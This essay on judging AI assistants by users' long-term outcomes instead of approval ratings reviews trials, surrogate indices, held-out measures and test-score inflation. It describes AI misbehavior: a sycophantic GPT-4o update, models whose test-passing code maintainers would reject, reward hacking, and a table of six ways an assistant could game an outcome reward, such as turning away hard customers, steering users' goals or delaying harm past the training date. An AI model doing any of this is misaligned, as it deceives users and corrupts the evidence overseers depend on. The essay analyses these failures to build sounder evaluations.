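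In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user. Each of 2,028 people talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after a conversation by 2.53 percentage points more than the relationship-avoiding ones did, but this benefit shrank over the four weeks. At the end, there was no detectable difference in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) or social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so the trial had enough people to detect a substantial benefit.

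In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead was only 4 points. First-session ratings would therefore have exaggerated how much people liked these versions in the long run. People who had used them also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points compared with people who had used the relationship-avoiding versions. In a parallel trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

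In that case, waiting would have made the ratings more informative. It might not have helped in the trial that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic assistant that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People consistently rated the sycophantic assistant as more understanding and helpful than the neutral one. Yet those given the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory, so the trial should be repeated before anyone puts much weight on the result.

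If the effect is real, it is a problem for hindsight feedback. Asked to rate the assistant after three weeks, these people would probably have rated it favourably, since they had no obvious reason to connect the assistant with how they felt about their friends. Their hindsight would be partial, like that of the buyer who never learned about the cheaper television. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. To test whether users are better off, researchers need to ask them about their lives as well as about the assistant.

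Early results can also make an assistant look worse than it is. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, compared an ordinary assistant for relationship advice with two personalised ones, one using summaries of earlier conversations and the other using survey answers. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised assistants, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The gap then narrowed, especially for the survey-based one. A one-session trial would have shown a stronger aversion to personalised advice than people had by the end of the week.

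Many other changes during those five days, such as growing closeness to the assistant, were similar in all three groups, so personalisation can't explain them. Every group had an assistant, so it is hard to tell how much of these changes came from using AI and how much from taking part in a study.

Benefits can be slow to appear as well. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 students a well-being app with an AI coach and put the others on a waiting list. The groups differed in positive mood only in the fourth and sixth weeks, so a two-week trial would have missed the difference. This is fairly weak evidence that the app works, because the students knew which group they were in and rated their own mood, and three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the app. But it is a reason not to abandon a new assistant after two disappointing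 weeks.

### Two older warnings

None of these trials followed people for more than six weeks. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, had years of data on 10,534 students and 421 teachers at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. All the calculus teachers used the same syllabus and exams and shared the marking, so lenient teachers couldn't raise their own students' grades. The students then had to take more advanced courses that built on calculus.

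Teachers whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better evaluations, but on average those students did worse in later courses. The calculus teacher who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh for results in the introductory course. Carrell and West point out that teachers saw the exam in advance and could spend their time on whatever would raise marks. The exam was more objective than student opinion, but here it was also a poor guide to lasting learning.

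The evidence for an outright reversal comes mainly from mathematics. In the abstract of their 2008 version, which covers all subjects, Carrell and West describe student evaluations only as "poor predictors" of later results.

People who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, tested two of them, encainide and flecainide. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the early sign but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could provoke fatal heart rhythms.

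### How often do early results mislead?

Such cases attract attention because they are surprising, and they may be unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop for 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The participants largely agreed that an effect seldom reverses direction between a short experiment and a long one. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases.

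This is good evidence that short experiments can be useful, although two months is still not very long. The evidence is also incomplete, because companies usually stop an experiment early if the results look very bad, so they know less about how the effects of harmful changes develop.

The participants also said that reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to how a platform judges the quality of its content. Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality material for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and ranked videos it classified as trashy lower. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than the comparison group.

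Replacing approval with hindsight feedback is a similar change because it alters which answers count as good, so the reassuring Netflix figure may not apply. Also, these companies were measuring activity, not whether people were better off.

### When can an early sign replace the outcome?

A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use in place of an outcome that takes longer to appear. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that a surrogate should meet. Let *G* be the assistant that a person was given, *S* the surrogate, *Y* the real outcome and *X* whatever the researchers knew about the person beforehand. Prentice's condition is

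$$Y \perp G \mid S, X$$

In words, among people with the same *S* and *X*, knowing which assistant they had doesn't help to predict *Y*. The heart drugs failed this test. They had suppressed the extra beats of everyone in the trial, yet knowing who then took a drug and who took a placebo helped a great deal to predict who would die.

One early measurement will rarely capture everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use older records that contain both the early measurements and the final outcome to estimate the average outcome for each kind of person:

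$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in a new trial, where the early measurements are available but the final outcome is not. With random assignment, the estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid \text{hindsight-trained}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid \text{approval-trained}\,]$$

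This equals the true Δ under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** people with the same *X* were equally likely to get either assistant, whatever their outcomes would have been. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** Prentice's condition holds in the trial.
- **Comparability:** people with the same *S* and *X* have the same average outcome in the old records and in the trial.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee surrogacy or comparability. The researchers also can't check either one with the data they have, because the old records don't show who had which assistant and the trial data don't yet include the final outcome.

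Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of results from four places. For Riverside, they used only the early results. For Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they ignored who had received the training and used the remaining data as the old records. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data gave an estimate close to Riverside's actual nine-year effect on employment. Its standard error was 35% smaller, because the index leaves out much of the luck that affects people's working lives over nine years.

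Saving seven and a half years is remarkable, but the four places were in the same state and ran similar programmes. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have correctly predicted long-term results for particular kinds of programme. Developers would need to run long trials before they could build such a library for AI advice.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a commercial study, used a surrogate index to estimate an effect on 18 months of revenue from just over a month of data. The estimate was indistinguishable from the real effect. Choosing whom to target by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice, so it mattered in this study how the early data were combined.

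### How a good surrogate fails

A surrogate can predict well for years and then fail because a new assistant affects it in a different way. Suppose all of a shop's customers buy a television, and the surrogate is whether they still have it after 30 days. In the shop's records, customers who kept the television had gained an average of $100 after a year, and customers who returned it had lost $50 in delivery costs. The index is therefore $100 for everyone who keeps the television and −$50 for everyone who returns it.

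With the old assistant, 60 out of 100 customers keep their set. The shop then tries two new assistants. One describes the products more accurately, so more people buy a set that suits them. The other recommends clearance models, which the shop won't take back, so 20 customers who would have returned an unsuitable set must keep it and lose the $600 they paid.

| Assistant | Keep a suitable set | Keep an unsuitable set | Return the set | Average gain predicted by the index | Actual average gain |
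|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 0 | 40 | $40 | $40 |
| More accurate | 80 | 0 | 20 | $70 | $70 |
| Clearance models | 60 | 20 | 20 | $70 | −$70 |

The index is exactly right for the accurate assistant. For the assistant that recommends clearance models, it predicts an improvement of $30 per customer, but the actual change is a loss of $110. Among customers who kept their set, the average outcome is a gain of $100 with the old assistant and a loss of $75 with this one. The average *Y* for the same *S* therefore depends on *G*, which violates Prentice's condition.

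A larger sample of old customers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because almost all of them had been able to return a set. Another early measurement might have revealed it. If the shop had also asked whether people were using the feature they bought the television for, the 20 dissatisfied customers would have stood out. Athey and colleagues also recommend adding early measurements. In their advertising example, clicks may predict purchases when the ads are informative but not when they are clickbait, and adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error.

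People and training can both exploit a surrogate's weaknesses, just as training exploits a simulator's. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a team that may start sending a notification every seven days because people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. Activity on day 7 then rises without the lasting interest that used to go with it. A hindsight rating after two weeks can fail in the same way if the real outcome takes a year, because the rating is then a surrogate too.

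The index can be wrong even when the new assistant uses the usual route. Film lovers may be more likely than other people both to keep a television and to enjoy it. Part of the link between keeping a set and enjoying it then comes from the kind of people who buy one, so persuading others to keep theirs will help less than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden differences lead to overestimates of long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction that needs further assumptions. Sigerson and colleagues mention a 21-month trial of advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service, in which estimates from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

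For this reason the workshop's participants preferred surrogates that past experiments had tested. They also warned that a surrogate index often gives a narrower confidence interval than the real outcome would, even though the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions are false. A developer could reasonably use an index to decide whether a new assistant deserves a long trial, but not as proof that the assistant leaves people better off in the long run.

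### People who drop out

The longer a study lasts, the more people stop replying. Luettgau and colleagues reached about 95% of their participants after two to three weeks, Kirk and colleagues kept 89% for four weeks, and about 90% of those who started Akbulut and colleagues' trial completed all five days. These rates are high, but the participants were paid to take part. A shop that emails its customers a year after a purchase would hear from far fewer.

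Researchers usually check whether the groups lost people at the same rate, as Luettgau and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues did. The check is useful, but equal rates don't rule out bias. Suppose two assistants each serve 1,000 customers, and in each group 600 customers end up with a suitable television and 100 never reply. With the approval-trained assistant, the missing customers are people who bought an unsuitable television and want nothing more to do with the shop. With the hindsight-trained assistant, they are people who found it rude but bought a suitable television. Among those who reply, the success rate is 600/900, or 67%, in the approval group and 500/900, or 56%, in the hindsight group, an 11-point gap even though the two assistants did equally well.

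Worst-case bounds show how much the missing people could matter. Suppose that 95% of each group replies, and that 60% of those replying in the approval group and 64% in the hindsight group have a suitable set. If everyone missing from the hindsight group had a bad outcome and everyone missing from the approval group had a good one, the hindsight group's four-point advantage would become a disadvantage of 1.2 points. If those missing outcomes were reversed, the advantage would be 8.8 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is as wide as the two groups' missing shares added together, so it is 10 points here and would be 22 if 89% of each group replied.

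Real drop-out is unlikely to be that extreme, and researchers can narrow the range by making a special effort to reach a random sample of the missing people. Better still, they can use records that don't depend on replies, such as refunds. Carrell and West had such records because the academy required students to take the later courses, even if a bad calculus teacher had made them hate mathematics.

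### People who say they followed the advice

Advice can help or harm people only if it changes what they do, so it makes sense to ask whether they followed it. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, 75.6% of one group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the group that talked about hobbies, a difference of about 16 points. Chatbots offer suggestions about hobbies too, so some of those 59.5% may well have acted on one. Others may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

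Comparing people who followed advice with those who didn't is also an unreliable way to judge the advice. In this trial, people who said they had followed advice on a personal problem improved by 0.11 points more than those who hadn't, but among people who had talked about hobbies, the difference was 0.17. The comparison can't show whether taking almost any suggestion is good for people, or whether those who were ready to make a change were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

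This is another reason to compare whole groups, but knowing what people did still helps explain the result. If an assistant has no effect, researchers will want to know whether the advice was bad or people ignored it. Where possible, they should check some of the answers against a record, such as a booking or a receipt.

### Choosing the follow-up period

For each kind of decision, researchers can list the ways in which bad advice could hurt someone. Records of people who made the same decision without AI will often show how long each kind of harm takes to appear. The follow-up should then last until most cases, say 90%, of the slowest harm that could change the verdict would have appeared. These are rough examples:

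| Advice about | What could go wrong | When it would appear | Minimum follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A television | It lacks a feature the buyer needs | When the buyer first tries to use it | One or two months |
| A quarrel with a friend | The friendship slowly fades | Over several months | Six months to a year |
| An online course | Employers ignore the certificate | After the course and a job search | A year or more |
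| A mortgage | The payments become unaffordable | When the interest rate changes | Some months after that date |

For effects that build up gradually, there is a simple formula. Suppose that an effect covers half of the remaining distance to its final size in every period of length *h*. The share that is visible after time *T* is

$$1 - 2^{-T/h}$$

According to Sigerson and colleagues, *h* is around one month when a social media platform changes its ranking and measures how many people use it each day. A two-week experiment would then show about 29% of the final effect, and seeing 90% would take 3.3 months. The formula doesn't work for effects that change direction, like Facebook's, or for harm that arrives on a fixed date, like a rise in mortgage payments.

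Researchers should measure follow-up time from when people are assigned to an assistant. If they counted from the date of purchase, and a frank assistant persuaded buyers to wait for the sales, they would measure the two groups at different times of year. They should also measure the outcome several times, because they can't tell from one late measurement whether a benefit is lasting or fading. The last measurement should come well after any date used in training, in case the assistant has learned to delay harm until after it.

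The length of use matters as well as the length of follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues followed people for weeks after one conversation, while Kirk and colleagues studied four weeks of regular use but not what happened after people stopped. An assistant that helps with a single purchase needs the first kind of study. One that people talk to every day needs both kinds, and the developer has to keep the old version running for the comparison group.

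By the end of a year, the developer may have replaced both assistants, but it doesn't have to delay every release until then. It can launch the new assistant based on early results, keep a randomly chosen share of users on the old one, and continue to measure both groups until the planned date. If the early results turn out to be wrong, the developer can at least withdraw the new assistant, and it will know not to rely on the same surrogate next time.

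## Which measures must be kept out of training?

At least one measure of how users are doing has to play no part in training the assistant, choosing between versions of it or deciding when to stop training. Testing the assistant on new people and new prompts, as developers routinely do, doesn't reveal a flaw in the measure itself. Following users for a year doesn't help much either if researchers then ask them the same question whose answers were used to train the assistant.

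### Four things to hold out

Suppose the television shop trains its assistant on five-star ratings, and the assistant learns to claim that every set plays 3D films. The shop can hold out four different things for the final test:

| Held out | Who or what the shop tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People | Customers who gave no ratings during training | They believe the false claims and give five stars |
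| Situations | Shoppers looking for a dishwasher | The assistant invents features for dishwashers and gets five stars |
| Time periods | Next year's customers and products | They give five stars too |
| The measure | Whether each set does what its buyer needed | Many sets can't play 3D films |

Holding out people, situations and time periods can still reveal that the assistant has memorised its training examples or works only for this year's televisions. But if the new customers also give ratings, the shop learns only whether high ratings carry over to them.

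Let *M* be the measure used in training, *Y* the real outcome on the same scale, and *B* the amount by which *M* exceeds *Y*. The difference between two assistants is then

$$\Delta M = \Delta Y + \Delta B$$

Testing more people gives a better estimate of Δ*M*, but it can't show how much of Δ*M* is real improvement and how much is Δ*B*. A held-out measure *H* has an error of its own, so comparing the two measures gives

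$$\Delta M - \Delta H = \Delta B_M - \Delta B_H$$

If the error in *H* is the same for both assistants, Δ*B*<sub>H</sub> is zero and the gap between the measures shows how much training has inflated *M*. Ideally, *H* is the real outcome.

A developer can't rule out inflation by showing that ratings matched outcomes before training, because training may make them diverge. School tests have the same problem. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses an argument by Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton that evidence gathered when little depends on a test can't justify using it to hold schools accountable.

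### Kentucky's school test

In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or sanctioned schools depending on their progress on a new state test called KIRIS, and teachers could earn money for better results (Education Week, 1998). A new group of pupils took the test each year, so the state was already holding out people and time periods. Samples of pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no such consequences for schools.

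In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the gains on KIRIS reflected real learning. They had reason to doubt it because fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus".

*Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) compared the two tests in mathematics. The table shows the share of pupils who reached each test's "proficient" level. The tests had different standards, so the last column puts the gains on a common scale.

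| Grade and test | 1992 | 1996 | Standardised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, state test | 5% | 14% | 0.32 |
| Grade 4, NAEP | 13% | 16% | 0.08 |
| Grade 8, state test | 13% | 28% | 0.38 |
| Grade 8, NAEP | 14% | 16% | 0.06 |

The gain on the state test was four times the NAEP gain in grade 4 and six times the NAEP gain in grade 8. Neither NAEP gain was statistically significant. If NAEP measured all the learning that mattered, inflation accounted for about three-quarters of the state gain in grade 4 and over four-fifths in grade 8.

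Teachers' accounts support this interpretation. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

But some of the gap could be real learning that NAEP missed. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, discussing a similar gap in Texas, argues that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a general one. The argument is weaker for Kentucky, which reportedly based its mathematics test on NAEP's framework.

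Kentucky also dropped multiple-choice questions from its tests and linked each year's scores to the previous year's, so small errors could add up over four years. Lee and colleagues point out that scores usually drop when a test's format changes, which would make the state's gains smaller.

The comparison with Maine is harder to explain. Maine's state test carried lower stakes, but its fourth-graders gained 0.39 on that test and only 0.03 on NAEP, a bigger gap than Kentucky's. If high stakes were the whole explanation, Kentucky should have had the bigger gap in both grades, but it had the bigger gap only in grade 8. However, 45 of the 60 points that Maine's fourth-graders gained came in a single year, just after the state had moved to a new format. A jump this sudden looks more like adjustment to the format, or an error in linking the scores, than the result of four years of better teaching.

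*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on inflated scores, calls the evidence that teaching to the test causes them "less than abundant" and objects that researchers have dismissed deliberate cheating by educators as a cause. The cause matters for deciding what to do about schools, but a held-out test is useful either way. Coaching and cheating both raise state test scores without an equal gain in learning, and comparing those scores with NAEP results can reveal both.

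Kentucky's technical manual advised against comparing the size of gains on different tests, but it also said that some of the improvement was likely to come from preparing pupils for the state test. Most of the early gain in mathematics was therefore probably not a general improvement in the subject, although two tests aren't enough to establish the exact share.

### What the developers' tests missed

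OpenAI had no equivalent of NAEP when it updated GPT‑4o in April 2025. Its trial of the update, which made the model more flattering, counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that it had added to the training reward. The trial used new conversations but relied largely on the kind of approval that had helped train the model.

Before the trial, OpenAI had tested the model in areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, even on the tests of behaviour. Its safety tests focused on malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide and health. None of the tests it required before release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

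The most independent evidence came from expert testers on OpenAI's staff, some of whom were uneasy about the model. Some were concerned mainly about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that trusting the trial over these impressions was the wrong decision, and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

One case can't show that experts' impressions are generally more reliable than trials, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. But when testers suspect a problem that click counts can't reveal, a trial that counts clicks is a poor reason to overrule them.

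Even when a program can check computer code automatically, code that passes the tests may not be good enough for a project to accept. Developers train models on whether their code passes such tests, then often evaluate them with more tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had people who maintain open-source software review AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that their projects had accepted.

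The models were from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, couldn't revise their work after criticism, so newer models with a chance to revise might do better. Even so, by asking people to apply a different standard, METR found a gap that testing the models on new programming problems would not have revealed.

### Why a hindsight rating isn't an outcome

A held-out measure is needed even when raters are asked to think about the long term. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, had people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, judge replies to Reddit users struggling with self-discipline, without telling them which replies came from AI models. The raters ranked the AI replies above the human ones, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit instead of overall effectiveness. But they didn't know what happened to anyone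 who followed the advice, so both rankings were forecasts.

People who give hindsight ratings know at least part of what happened, but their ratings are still opinions of the assistant. Such ratings can favour worse advice even when every rater is fully informed. Suppose customers give five stars if they end up ahead and one star if they lose money. One assistant recommends a product that leaves every buyer $50 better off. Another recommends a product that gains 90% of buyers $100 and loses the others $100, for an average gain of $80. The first assistant averages 5 stars and the second averages 4.6. Training on these ratings would favour the first assistant, even though its customers gain $30 less on average.

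People also judge decisions by results that the decision-maker couldn't have known, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions to undergraduates, including medical decisions and monetary gambles. The students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and were also told how the decision turned out. They rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. Those who were asked said results shouldn't affect their judgement, but results affected it anyway.

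Outcome bias doesn't necessarily ruin training. If good advice leads to good results more often than bad advice does, much of the luck will average out over thousands of ratings. A consistent mismatch between ratings and outcomes is a greater danger, as with the customers who give five stars for any gain.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning a result, that it was easier to predict than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling some people how a historical event had ended and asking how likely that ending had been. They gave it a higher probability than people who hadn't been told. Suppose an assistant correctly says that a television has a 70% chance of suiting a buyer. The 30% of buyers it doesn't suit may feel that the assistant should have known, and rate the assistant lower for being honest about the uncertainty.

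Even a fair-minded rater may blame the wrong decision for a bad outcome. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Each game lasted up to seven minutes, and early decisions affected what players could do later. The timing of the defence affected the score most, and players did best when they sent out defensive aircraft late and a few at a time. But after a bad game, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack, which affected the score less.

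Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players misjudged what had gone wrong. Their study is small, and they inferred what players blamed from what the players changed in the next game, so some players may just have been experimenting. But someone disappointed with a television faces a similar problem, because the fault could lie with the assistant, the manufacturer, the delivery company or their own decision to ignore a warning.

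For these reasons, good hindsight ratings aren't enough to show that hindsight training helps people. A model trained on hindsight ratings and then judged by them has been tested only on the measure it was trained on. Replacing the ratings with a more objective score may not solve the problem. Liang and colleagues scored purchases mainly on a fact that the simulated customers had already learned during training, and AdLlama's trial measured clicks, which its training had rewarded.

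### How to keep a measure independent

The people who train the assistant shouldn't choose or run the final test. If they know what it contains, they may add training examples that resemble it, even without meaning to. The final test should also use a different instrument from the one used in training. If an outside team sends customers the same questionnaire as the training team, an assistant that has learned to charm people will do well on both. The outside team could instead have buyers write down their needs before they talk to the assistant, and later have a technician check whether the television meets them. Because the needs are recorded first, the assistant can't improve its result by talking buyers into wanting whatever the shop has in stock.

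The developer shouldn't see any results from the held-out measure until it has chosen the final model, as in the test with Bansal and colleagues' sealed business. It is especially tempting to use the measure to choose a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. Suppose the shop saves 20 checkpoints and asks customers of each how much they gained from their purchase. If the averages vary with a standard deviation of $10, the highest will typically be about $19 above the mean. If all the variation is luck, the checkpoint with the highest average is no better than the others, and the shop can find that out by trying it on new customers.

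Surveying more customers won't fix a flawed measure. Suppose the shop has asked so many people that luck no longer matters, and that half of the variance in reported gains between checkpoints comes from real gains and half from how well the assistant persuades people that they got a bargain. Then, on average, only about $9 of the best checkpoint's $19 advantage is real. New customers would still report the full $19, because the assistant would persuade them too. The shop used reported gains to choose the model, so it needs another measure to test it.

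A held-out measure becomes less independent each time it guides a decision. After withdrawing an update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. If it rejects the versions that fail and keeps revising the model until one passes, the final model may have stopped flattering people only in the kinds of conversation the tests cover. The tests would still catch many bad versions, but OpenAI would need different evidence to know how much sycophancy remained.

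A developer that expects to make several major decisions should prepare several measures. After each decision, it can move the measure it used to its routine tests and use a new one for the next. It can keep using a measure that completely and accurately records the real outcome, such as how much money each customer lost, because there is no gap between the measure and the goal to exploit. But it needs to apply that measure to new customers each time, to avoid choosing a model that was merely lucky.

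### What if the held-out measure is worse?

A developer may have millions of ratings but only a few hundred televisions that anyone has checked, and it could reasonably object that the held-out measure is too noisy to be useful. Noise does mean that a trial needs more people, twice as many if only half of the variation in the measure reflects real differences between people's outcomes.

NAEP has this weakness. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares changes in state test scores and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024. It estimates that a two-year change in a state's NAEP score has a reliability of 0.45, which means less than half of the variation in these changes reflects real differences in progress. Changes in state test scores were somewhat more reliable, at 0.49 to 0.61.

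But a precise measure can still be wrong. The typical size of the total error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + SE^2}$$

Suppose ratings overstate the benefit of an assistant by $30, with a standard error of $5, while the held-out measure has no bias but a standard error of $20. The typical error is then about $30 for the ratings and $20 for the held-out measure. With four times as many customers, the ratings' error stays at about $30 and the held-out measure's error falls to $10. If the ratings overstated the benefit by only $5, their typical error with the original number of customers would be about $7, and they would be the better measure. The developer can't know which case applies without an independent measure of the bias.

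A developer can still use the ratings, however. State test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, but the real changes in the two were closely related, with an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83. Reardon and colleagues corrected for the average difference and for noise, and could then sometimes estimate the real change on NAEP more accurately from state results than from NAEP's own figures. The developer could similarly use a few hundred checked purchases to correct a much larger number of ratings.

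But the correction has to suit the assistant. Kentucky's gaps in mathematics in the 1990s work out to 0.12 and 0.16 every two years on a roughly comparable scale, so subtracting 0.05 would have left most of each gap. A new training method may also inflate ratings more than earlier methods did, so the developer should estimate the correction again for each new method.

A held-out measure can also be biased. Kentucky's average fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose 5.9 points from 1994 to 1998, with a standard error of 2.1. But Lauress Wise notes that the share of pupils excluded from the average also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the additional excluded pupils would have scored 40 points below average, including them would have reduced the gain by about 2 points, and the remaining gain would not have been statistically significant.

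Wise used the excluded pupils' results on the state test to estimate how they would have done on NAEP. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that research of this kind led the US Department of Education to announce that the gain was significant after all. So Kentucky's fourth-graders may really have been reading better by 1998, and the state test, though less trustworthy than NAEP, helped to confirm it.

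A measure can also be so independent that it has little to do with what the assistant does. A shopping assistant might save people $100 on a television without detectably affecting their satisfaction with life. Researchers should decide what "better off" means for the task and choose a held-out measure that covers it at least as well as the training measure does. For televisions, the measure could combine the price, whether the set meets the buyer's needs and whether the buyer still uses it after a year. Before the trial, researchers can test the measure on past customers to see whether it distinguishes those who bought a suitable set from those who didn't. If it doesn't, finding no difference between two assistants is almost no evidence that they serve buyers equally well.

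## How can a real gain be told from a new way of gaming the measure?

Gaming a measure means raising it without improving what it should indicate. Researchers call this reward hacking when a trained model does it. Hindsight feedback blocks one form of gaming, because a false claim that a product plays 3D films earns no reward once the buyer has tried to watch one. But the assistant is then trained to improve whatever consequence the developer records, and it can learn to improve that record without helping anyone.

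A gain is more likely to be real if it remains when researchers count everyone who started, look for harms that training didn't penalise, and train the assistant harder. Two US hospital policies show what can go wrong without the first two checks, and experiments with language models show why the third matters.

### Six ways to game a consequence

Suppose the television shop rewards its assistant whenever a buyer reports being satisfied after a month. The assistant could raise its score in any of these ways:

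| Route | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy cases | It sends customers with unusual needs to another shop | Count everyone who opened a conversation |
| Steering people to easy goals | It talks a man who wants 3D films into wanting a bigger screen | Record each customer's goal before the conversation |
| Lowering expectations | It warns that most televisions disappoint, so a mediocre one comes as a relief | Have somebody who hasn't read the conversation judge the result |
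| Influencing reports | It tells buyers to blame any fault on the delivery company | Compare the reports with refunds, repairs and inspections |
| Harming what nobody measures | It finds a suitable set but adds an overpriced warranty | Track total spending and other likely harms |
| Delaying harm | It recommends a payment plan whose high charges start in the second month | Measure again well after the date used in training |

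A model can learn to give these answers without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever happened to come before a high score. Some of the answers could also be good service, since the other shop may have exactly what the customer needs and a warning about cheap televisions may be true. Measuring outcomes for all customers, including those who went elsewhere, helps to distinguish gaming from good service, because customers who left on good advice will have good outcomes too.

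The definition of Δ already includes every user who received an assistant, so a trial that follows it will expose an assistant that turns difficult customers away. The shop's training reward does not reveal this behavior, because it comes only from people who bought something.

### Surgeon report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a surgeon who took difficult cases wouldn't look incompetent. Early studies of the New York scheme found dramatic improvements among patients who had the operation.

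Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) objected in *Is More Information Better?* that those studies left out everyone who didn't have surgery. In an invented example, a hospital operates on 800 mildly ill patients, of whom 2% die, and 200 severely ill patients, of whom 10% die. Its death rate is 3.6%. It then stops operating on the severely ill, and 20% of them die without surgery. The published rate falls to 2%, but deaths among the same 1,000 people rise from 36 to 56. Adjusting for how ill patients were would correct this only if the records captured everything surgeons could see.

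Dranove and colleagues therefore studied elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. Using insurance records for about 1.77 million such patients between 1987 and 1994, the researchers compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They ran the analysis with two possible starting dates for the effect.

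| Patients | Outcome within a year | Change linked to report cards (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | Death | −1.0 to −1.2 |
| All with a heart attack | Death | +0.45 |
| All with a heart attack | Return to hospital with heart failure | +0.5 |
| Heart attack, and in hospital the year before | Return to hospital with heart failure | +2.1 |

The improvement that earlier researchers had seen appeared only among patients who had surgery, and the patients having surgery had also become healthier to begin with. Dranove and colleagues used hospital costs in the year before the operation as a sign of illness, and these costs fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states. Heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such fall.

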